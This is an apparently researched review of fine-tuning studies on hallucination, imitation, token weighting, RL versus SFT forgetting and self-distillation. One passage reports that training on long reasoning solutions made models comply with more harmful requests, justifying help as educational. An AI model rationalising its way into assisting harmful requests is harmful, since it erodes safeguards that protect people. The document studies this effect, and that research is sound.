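Changing the wording doesn't help when the answer contains a fact that the model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, isolated this problem with short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first tested which questions PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, could already answer. They asked it each question ten times, with a different set of worked examples each time, and for each set they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples.

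They called a fact "highly known" if the model's most likely answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right. Facts the model never got right were "unknown" and made up 36 per cent of the total. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned everything, and its accuracy had fallen. The researchers summarised the pattern with the equation

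accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the fractions of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. When half the examples are unknown, accuracy is 40.6 per cent once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. It falls to 36.4 per cent once the model has learned the unknown ones too.

The damage was much worse when every training fact was unknown. After 50 passes, accuracy on highly known facts was 55.8 per cent, compared with 98.4 per cent after training on highly known facts alone. But when training on the unknown facts stopped at the best point, accuracy was still 95.6 per cent. In the mixed datasets, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference if training stopped at the best point. The harm required both unfamiliar content and long training, so this experiment also supports both sides of the dispute over what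 causes forgetting.

A popular explanation is that the model learns to guess because training rewards it for producing answers it has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues tested a remedy by replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered was then 61.8 per cent and didn't fall with longer training. At the best stopping point, the model answered only 58.7 per cent of questions, so it got 36 per cent of all questions right, compared with 43 per cent under ordinary training. It got 22 per cent of all questions wrong, compared with 57 per cent under ordinary training.

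A later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), favours another explanation. The researchers reproduced the effect on Qwen and Llama models, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points. They then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The answers were real countries in both cases, and the model learned all the invented facts.

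Training on a million invented facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names in those facts looked real, but by no more than 4 points when the names were identifiers. Names between these extremes had intermediate effects. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representation.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which similar names share storage. An update that links Bergadena to Greece also makes the model associate Milan more with Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two names' representations. This resembles the style theorem of Liang and colleagues, in which damage spreads through features that old and new prompts share.

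If the model were only learning to guess, real-looking names should do as much harm as identifiers. But a model might learn to guess only about places with odd identifiers, which would not affect its answers about real cities. The experiment also covers a single kind of fact, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found harm on kinds of question that were absent from training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which could explain this wider harm.

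### Copying a stronger model

A weak model that imitates a strong one faces mismatches in both style and knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. All three models had previously only been pretrained. Crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

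However, the imitators were no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. In one example, the imitator compared two reinforcement learning algorithms in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. Its content was completely wrong, which crowdworkers without expertise would easily miss.

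Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of one factual benchmark brought the model's accuracy on that benchmark close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating ChatGPT broadly would require an enormous and much more varied dataset.

Later results show that a model can learn more than style from a modest dataset. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 14.7 to 66.0 per cent. Scores also rose from 37.5 to 55.1 on programming and from 44.1 to 63.3 on graduate-level science, though the training data included neither subject.

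The two experiments differ in several ways. Ren, Wang and colleagues kept only solutions with correct final answers, and these solutions included the trial and error that led to the answer. They went through the data eight times instead of once and started from a much stronger base model. When they repeated the training with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, it gained little or nothing. This fits Gudibande's conclusion that the base model matters most, but "false promise" is too pessimistic for models that are already capable.

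Ren, Wang and colleagues also compared human and model solutions to the same problems, leaving out the model's trial and error. Training on the human solutions lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent and its instruction-following score from 64.2 to 52.8. Training on Qwen3-32B's solutions raised the scores to 40.3 and 71.7. The researchers blame the quality of the human solutions, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps. Ren, Wu and Liu would say the human solutions were less familiar to the model. Both explanations could be right, because the two sets of solutions differed in both quality and familiarity.

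### Solutions too difficult for the student

A correct solution can also be too complicated for the learner. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten instruction-tuned models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Two teachers of the same size wrote the solutions. One wrote long solutions with a lot of checking and reconsidering, and the other wrote short ones. The average scores on five mathematics tests, for the students from the Qwen2.5 family, were:

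| Student's parameters | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama students followed the same pattern. Teacher size had a similar effect. The smallest Qwen student averaged 20.4 after training on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 after training on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter one. Small differences in these averages mean little, because one of the five tests has only 30 problems.

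The tokens whose ranking changed most during training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but". Small students may therefore be imitating the style of careful reasoning without being able to reason that way. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one long solution for every four short ones, which was better than training on either kind alone.

These students trained for only two passes, which may put long solutions at a disadvantage. Ren, Wang and colleagues found that scores outside mathematics often fell early in training on long solutions, then recovered and eventually passed the base model's. Their 14-billion-parameter model followed instructions worse than before training after one pass, but better after eight. An overly aggressive schedule, with a high, constant learning rate and 16 passes, lowered scores again. The text was the same throughout,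 so the training settings alone determined whether those abilities ended up above or below where they started. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter model didn't recover even with extra training, so too little training doesn't fully explain small students' difficulties.

This also complicates the finding that Qwen3-32B's demonstrations caused broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. Cheng and colleagues trained for one and a half passes over the data, or about 117 updates, while Ren, Wang and colleagues trained for 640 updates at the same peak learning rate. Gemma's scores may have been measured during the early dip. When Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma3-27B-Base for longer, it improved substantially outside mathematics, though less smoothly than the Qwen models. That Gemma model was larger and had only been pretrained, so the comparison isn't exact.

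The same researchers also ran a cleaner test of fit, keeping the learner the same but using demonstrations written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-32B. The results were similar, with only modest differences in scores. The author apparently didn't need to come from the learner's own family, at least when both authors were strong reasoning models and training was long enough.

Training on the long solutions also made models comply with more harmful requests than training on the same answers without the trial and error did. The trained models' replies to such requests often included reasoning that justified helping, for instance that the purpose was educational. A detector found this pattern in 67.3 per cent of replies after training on the full solutions, 31.0 per cent after training without the trial and error, and 6.3 per cent before training.

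### Confident conflicts

All these experiments change whole answers, but the model being trained may already give most tokens in an answer a high probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) reports that, before fine-tuning, strong base models gave 73 to 81 per cent of the demonstrated tokens a probability above 0.55. Any damage from mismatch presumably comes from the remaining tokens.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to "confident conflicts", tokens where the model assigns high probability to one continuation and the demonstration has another. The researchers identify these tokens by two measurements, a low probability for the demonstrated token and low entropy over the possible next tokens. Low probability alone isn't enough, because it can also occur when the model is uncertain. Entropy, −Σ p log p, separates the two cases because it is low when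 the model's probability is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many.

In a pilot experiment, ignoring the loss on tokens in the lowest 15 per cent for both probability and entropy nearly removed the forgetting on the benchmarks tested. The full method multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by its maximum, log 20.

Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.05. If the model gives the other 0.95 to a single token, the entropy is 0.20 and the weight is 0.07. If instead 20 tokens each have a probability of 0.05, the entropy is 3.0 and the weight is 1. Ordinary SFT pushes the demonstrated token's score up by 0.95 in both cases, while the weighted version pushes it up by 0.06 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

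The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. The average scores were:

| Model | Tests | Before | SFT | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
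| GLM4-9B | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 |

The weighting prevented most of the forgetting in the two Qwen models but only about a third of it in GLM4. For Qwen3-4B, most of the loss under ordinary SFT came from one Chinese-language test, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5. The method also reduced forgetting after medical training and, to a lesser extent, after training to use software tools.

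Diao and colleagues conclude that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. In their pilot, removing updates at the tokens where these conflicts occur prevents forgetting, but those updates are also some of the largest in training. The entropy weights never exceed 1, so they shrink the training signal overall, much as a lower learning rate would. Removing equally large updates at tokens where the model is unsure would better test whether the conflict itself causes the forgetting.

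Weighting tokens by probability is a simpler alternative. *Beyond Log Likelihood* tests a loss of −p instead of −log p, which multiplies each token's usual gradient by p. Improbable tokens therefore have less influence on training, whether the model is confident or unsure. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a judge preferred the results to those of ordinary SFT in 57 to 58 per cent of cases. The advantage grew with model size, but this model's learning rate was also one-fiftieth of the 3-billion-parameter model's, so size may not be the reason. In tests by Diao and colleagues, models trained with a similar probability weighting learned less mathematics and forgot more than those trained with the entropy method.

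### Whether well-fitting demonstrations teach anything new

One objection to fitting demonstrations to the model is that a dataset could score perfectly on fit and still be useless, because a model learns almost nothing from answers it was already sure to give.

Several of these experiments suggest that the most useful demonstrations differ somewhat from what the model already does. Gekhman and colleagues got an overall accuracy of 43.6 per cent from training on maybe-known facts, against 40.5 per cent from training on highly known ones. The gain was largest on maybe-known test facts, where accuracy was 69.9 per cent against 60.1. The model became better at retrieving facts it could already sometimes produce, which is useful but doesn't add new knowledge.

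In experiments by Li and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 39.4 after training on its own model's solutions and 43.4 after training on short solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. The largest Qwen student gained most from the long solutions, which were harder to imitate.

A model's own answers can also be right for the wrong reasons. Ren, Wu and Liu trained Mistral only on commonsense questions it had answered correctly, and it scored 58.6 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent when trained on human explanations. They read its answers and found that many reached the right choice through unsound reasoning. Rewriting is also limited, because the learner must be able to follow the original. Only 24 per cent of the algebra solutions Mistral rewrote passed the researchers' check for correctness.

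New procedures seem easier to teach than new facts. Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent, although Countdown involves little mathematics beyond arithmetic. Training on solutions to mathematics problems that left out the trial and error raised the score only to 17.0 per cent. The model had apparently learned from Countdown to try an approach, check it and go back, though it may already have done this occasionally. Countdown training barely improved the mathematics of a weaker 20-billion-parameter model.

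Removing every poorly fitting token can therefore remove what the model needs to learn. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3-4B forgot little, but its mathematics score fell to 65.6, below the 68.3 it had before training. A model learns almost nothing from tokens it already predicts confidently and correctly, so the useful training it missed was probably in the discarded tokens where the demonstration contradicted a confident prediction. Giving low-entropy tokens less weight instead of discarding them avoided this loss in mathematics, but the researchers warn against using this method to correct outdated facts, because it would suppress the updates needed to correct them.

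## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with training on the model's own outputs

In the experiments on authorship, the training text mostly stayed fixed once training began. Other researchers have the model write new answers as it trains, and test whether it forgets less. In 2025, groups at MIT and Princeton reported that it does, and concluded that SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy. In reply, Joshi, Srebro and Malach reran several of the earlier comparisons with gentler SFT settings in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), and most of the forgetting disappeared.

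### Comparing the best runs of each method

Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT fine-tuned an already instruction-tuned model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, which involves turning a user's request into the correct software call. They used the same prompts for SFT and RL. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer.

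For RL, the researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. They used groups of 64, rewards of 1 or 0, and no KL penalty. They measured retention as the average score on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following, working out what a pronoun refers to, and programming.

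A single choice of settings could favor either method, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each. The SFT runs covered five learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, four batch sizes, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two passes through the data. They then compared the methods' frontiers, meaning the best retention each achieved at a given accuracy on the new task.

RL's frontier was almost flat, so models improved on the new task and lost almost nothing elsewhere. SFT's frontier sloped downwards. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp loss of other abilities. In chemistry and tool use, models kept some of their other abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost them quickly as that accuracy approached its maximum. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off in chemistry.

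### A toy task with many right answers

Training language models hundreds of times is expensive, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute called ParityMNIST. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a picture of a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

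RL rewarded any label of the right parity. One version of SFT trained the model to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. All these labels were correct, but the choice among correct labels was arbitrary, like an expert's preference for one of several valid solutions.

The researchers trained about 500 models per method, counting versions saved partway through. When they plotted forgetting against KL(base‖trained), measured on the digits, the results from every method fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The R² was 0.93 for KL(trained‖base), but only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the fit with KL(base‖trained) was looser, with an R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in their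 estimates.

If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, SFT should do well when its labels stay close to that model. In the toy task, one can calculate the ideal labels, which keep the base network's relative probabilities for the correct digits. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off.

This is strong evidence that RL's advantage in the toy task came from the answers it led the network towards, since SFT could reach similar ones. The evidence is weaker for language models, where the researchers couldn't repeat the test because nobody can list every correct solution to a chemistry problem and calculate the ideal mixture.

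### How recent the model's own answers must be

Chen and colleagues at Princeton used instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: instruction following, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, or Countdown. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. They generated the SFT demonstrations with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

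They also tried Self-SFT, their name for SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. The smallest Llama model lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after ordinary SFT. This suggests that forgetting depends on more than who wrote the training text, since Self-SFT should otherwise have caused little of it. One possible reason for the larger loss is that Self-SFT kept up to five answers per prompt and so may have made several times as many updates.

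Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data worked much better. Qwen models trained this way matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers collected during an RL run produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than RL itself. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit without generating new answers at every update.

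Chen and colleagues were less convinced that KL explains forgetting. Across the small models, methods and tasks they tested, the correlation between KL(base‖trained) and forgetting was only 0.52. For example, after training on MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 with Self-SFT and 9.2 with SFT, but its performance dropped more with Self-SFT (14.0 points) than with SFT (11.9). The pooled correlation probably understates the relationship, because KL was around 800 or more for SFT on Countdown and below 65 on the other tasks, but the drops were similar. RL had by far the lowest KL and the least forgetting on every task.

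### Lai and colleagues' rival explanation

Lai and colleagues also reported in 2025 that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but explained it differently. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's team credited learning from negative examples. According to Chen and colleagues, the team credited implicit regularisation from a particular way of calculating each answer's weight, or "advantage". The two descriptions overlap because, in GRPO, subtracting the average reward for a group of answers gives the wrong ones a negative weight.

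Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of negative examples in chemistry with four training methods:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, ignores wrong answers when the rewards are 1 and 0. SimPO raises the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one. REINFORCE had much the same trade-off as GRPO, and SimPO resembled SFT, so the source of the answers made the difference in this case.

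Chen and colleagues also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE. The table gives the points gained on the new task, followed by the average points lost on the others, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
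| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE caused far less forgetting than SFT, which counts against Lai's explanation as the main one but doesn't rule out a smaller effect. On instruction following, both models lost more with REINFORCE than with GRPO and gained less. Llama's good retention after REINFORCE on Countdown is also weak evidence, because it learned so little that it had less opportunity to forget.

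Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference either, except when Llama trained on instruction following.

### How self-distillation fine-tuning works

RL needs a way to score answers, and a developer who has bought demonstrations may not have one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed a way to learn on-policy from demonstrations alone, which they call self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It relies on the fact that a language model can often do a task better when its prompt includes an example. The same model serves as a student, which sees only the question, and as a teacher, which also sees the demonstration. Each training step goes as follows:

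1. The student writes its own answer to the question.
2. The teacher reads the question and the demonstration, along with an instruction to give a response of its own.
3. For every token in the student's answer, the teacher calculates what it would have written next at that point.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way, between 1 and 5 per cent, towards the student's new weights.

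For a question x, a demonstration c and a student answer y, the loss is

L = Σₜ KL(teacher(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

The original derivation puts the student first in the KL divergence, but the researchers found that putting the teacher first worked better. Joshi and colleagues report that the SDFT researchers later confirmed they had used this version in their experiments.

Suppose a student model is choosing between two software functions and gives the right one a probability of 0.3. The teacher, which has seen the demonstration, gives it 0.9. The SDFT update raises that function's score by the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.6. Now suppose the student starts a sentence with "Then" with probability 0.8 and "Next" with probability 0.2, and the demonstration has "Next". SFT would raise the score of "Next" by 0.8. The teacher mostly keeps its usual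 wording and might give "Next" a probability of only 0.3, so SDFT would raise the score by 0.1. The student learns which function to call and mostly keeps its own style.

SDFT also addresses exposure bias, because the teacher provides a training signal on the student's own prefixes, including those with mistakes. It resembles DAgger, with the teacher replacing the human expert.

The approach works only if the teacher is good. On tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of problems unaided and all of them with a demonstration. The perfect score is unsurprising because the demonstration contains the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found them all valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

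### SDFT's results and its cost

Shenfeld and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare SDFT with SFT on chemistry, tool use and medical questions. They measured retention with the six benchmarks from *RL's Razor*. The base model averaged 65.5 on them.

| New task | Before | After SFT | After SDFT | Retention, SFT | Retention, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
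| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT did better than SFT on both measures for every task. The largest loss under SFT was in instruction following, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 after training on chemistry. When the researchers trained one model on all three tasks in turn, SDFT preserved the earlier skills, while SFT lost much of each skill as soon as training moved to the next task.

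SDFT could also teach new facts. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have seen in pretraining, and had GPT-5 write questions about them. Models trained with SDFT answered 89 per cent of the questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 per cent for SFT. On questions that relied on the new facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98 per cent and SFT 80 per cent.

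SDFT takes more computation and time than SFT because the student has to write an answer for every training example. The researchers estimated that it needs about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time. Joshi and colleagues later estimated that SDFT training costs 1.9 times as much as SFT, or 1.3 times as much when the cost of evaluating the models is included. By either estimate, the extra cost is small compared with the price of demonstrations from human experts.

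### Where self-distillation fails

SDFT works poorly with weak models because they make poor teachers. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but about four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. It was also difficult to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, because the teacher tends to keep its existing way of writing. Some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", which they had learned from a teacher that had been given a text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens fixed this.

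Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SDFT barely taught models recent news. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 5.8 per cent of questions correctly after SDFT and 48.3 per cent after SFT, and two smaller Qwen models showed similar gaps. Zhu and colleagues explain that a student model that hasn't learned a subject generates mostly wrong answers, and it learns little from the teacher's predictions of how to continue them.

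The teachers had different information, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one on natural disasters. In the disaster experiment the teacher saw both the article and the answer, while Zhu's teacher saw only the correct response. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave their teacher only the article, accuracy fell from 89 to 75 per cent, and with only the answer it was lower still. The models and training settings also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

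SDFT also lowered Llama's score on tool use from 52.6 to 35.1 per cent, while SFT raised it to 66.0. But Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, and a separately tuned SDFT run might have done better. Llama's average score on older abilities stayed at 66.0 after SDFT, but retention means little when a model has failed to learn the new task.

A variant called gold-conditioned distillation keeps the teacher but has it predict each token of the original demonstration instead of the student's answer. The student generates no text during training, which saves time. Where the teacher's predictions were uncertain, SFT raised the probability of the demonstrated token to 0.94, while the variant raised it to 0.86 and left more probability for plausible alternatives. Averaged over four tasks, the variant beat SFT by 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. Retention after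 training on tool use improved by less than a point. Softer targets therefore help a little, but they don't account for the much larger differences between SFT and SDFT in the original experiments.

Self-distillation can also damage the skill it is meant to improve. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to five "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. The teacher saw full solutions to mathematics problems. Average scores on three mathematics competitions fell for all five models. The largest drop was from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent, and the smallest was from 61.2 to 60.4 per cent.

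A larger teacher raised the weakest model's score from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent when it did not see the solution, but lowered it to 35.0 per cent when it did. A teacher that is given the solution does not need to reconsider, so training with it discourages the student from using words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then reasons more briefly, even though it has no solution to rely on. The trained models matched or beat the originals when answers had to be short, but fell behind when longer reasoning was allowed.

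In the earlier experiments, SDFT raised the score of a thinking model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent on medical questions, while SFT on answers without reasoning lowered it to 23.5 per cent. Medical questions may need less backtracking than competition mathematics. Still, Kaur and colleagues show that training on a model's own outputs does not by itself protect the model's abilities, because a teacher's feedback can penalise useful habits.

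### Rerunning the comparisons with gentler settings

Learning rate was an obvious alternative explanation, and Chen and colleagues had tested it for Self-SFT. A rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same score on the target task even after ten passes through the data. Lin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (ICLR 2026). Joshi and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that smaller learning rates can reduce the loss of general abilities while keeping comparable performance on the new task.

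Joshi and colleagues then returned to the settings in which SFT had looked worst. For tool use, they trained the same Qwen model on the same data as in the SDFT experiments, with two passes and an average over three runs:

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |
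| SDFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 |

The gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower than the other on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and retained 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. Most of the difference in retention came from instruction following, where the gentler run scored 69.9 and the other 40.1, and from programming.

The SDFT experiments had already included the gentler combination among their SFT settings. The SDFT paper reported the run that scored best on the new task, and that rule can favour a run that causes more forgetting just because it gets one more answer right. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the reported amount of SFT forgetting, even when they chose runs the same way, and they don't know why.

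They found the same pattern in the Princeton comparisons. The table again gives points gained on the new task and average points lost on the others:

| Model | New task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
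| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction following | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

On MMLU, the larger model learned more with gentler SFT than in the original run and forgot nothing on average, so the original run was a bad one. In the other cases, SFT and GRPO still differed. The 1-billion-parameter model lost a few points under gentle SFT and almost none under GRPO.

For the larger model, Chen and colleagues' paper gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but Joshi and colleagues' reruns used 5 × 10⁻⁵, the value in the training script that Chen's group had released. The reruns reproduced the severe forgetting in the published results, which suggests that the script records the original learning rate more accurately than the paper does.

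Gentle SFT used a smaller batch as well as a lower learning rate. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gives eight times as many updates per pass over the data, so the model takes many small steps instead of a few large ones. That may be why gentle SFT learned the task here when Chen's low-rate runs did not, although Chen's runs also used different answers and a smaller model.

Gentler settings also worked when the model learned tasks in sequence. After training on chemistry, aggressive SFT on tool use reached 64.3 per cent but made the model lose much of what it had learned about chemistry. Lowering the learning rate and batch size for the tool-use stage alone let the model learn both tasks and keep its general abilities about as well as SDFT did.

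### A bar exam where self-distillation still won

For a fairer comparison, Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT and SDFT by the same rule. They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, with two teacher update rates for SDFT, and picked the run with the highest value of

(points gained on the new task) − (average points lost on earlier abilities)

They widened the retention suite to nine categories by adding mathematics and two safety tests, and added questions from the Multistate Bar Examination for American lawyers as a new task. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

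| New task | Method | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam SDFT was clearly better, gaining more and losing about half as much on other tasks. The model needed a high learning rate to learn the law through SFT, and its mathematics score then fell by 19 points, compared with 2 under SDFT. With losses limited to 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the bar exam, while SDFT could gain 18.5. The result held for a 14-billion-parameter model, though both methods caused smaller losses. After training on the bar exam, SFT lost 5.3 points and SDFT lost 3.0.

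SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates and did less damage than SFT when the rate was far too high. But choosing the SDFT run with the best bar-exam score still lost another 3.1 points elsewhere, for a gain of 0.1 points on the exam. For SFT on chemistry, choosing the best-scoring run gained 2.2 points and lost 7.1 elsewhere.

Averaging masks some losses. After the selected SFT run on chemistry, instruction following fell by 9 points while programming rose by 6. Under SDFT, instruction following fell by almost 16 points. Either drop would be substantial for a developer whose users mainly want a model to follow instructions.

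Tuning for retention means testing every trial model for it, which costs money. Joshi and colleagues found that three of the nine categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) were enough to pick the same runs as the full suite. They also described a search that starts with small batches and lowers the learning rate whenever the loss exceeds 2 points. It tried four settings instead of 21 and found the best run for chemistry and tool use, but fell 2.7 points short of the best combined score for the bar exam.

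### What remains of each claim

Learning new abilities through SFT does not inevitably make a model lose old ones. On several tasks where SFT had seemed to cause catastrophic forgetting, models learned the new skill from the same demonstrations with little loss of old abilities once researchers changed the learning rate and batch size.

The frontiers in *RL's Razor* are harder to dismiss because they show the best retention SFT could reach at each level of accuracy, not just the runs with the best new-task scores. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the comparison with RL on those tasks, but their chemistry result conflicts with the paper's finding that SFT to high accuracy causes substantial losses even in 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Their tuned 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of only 0.8 points on the six kinds of ability that *RL's Razor* tested, while its chemistry score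 doubled. Both groups used the same set of chemistry questions, and nobody has explained the difference.

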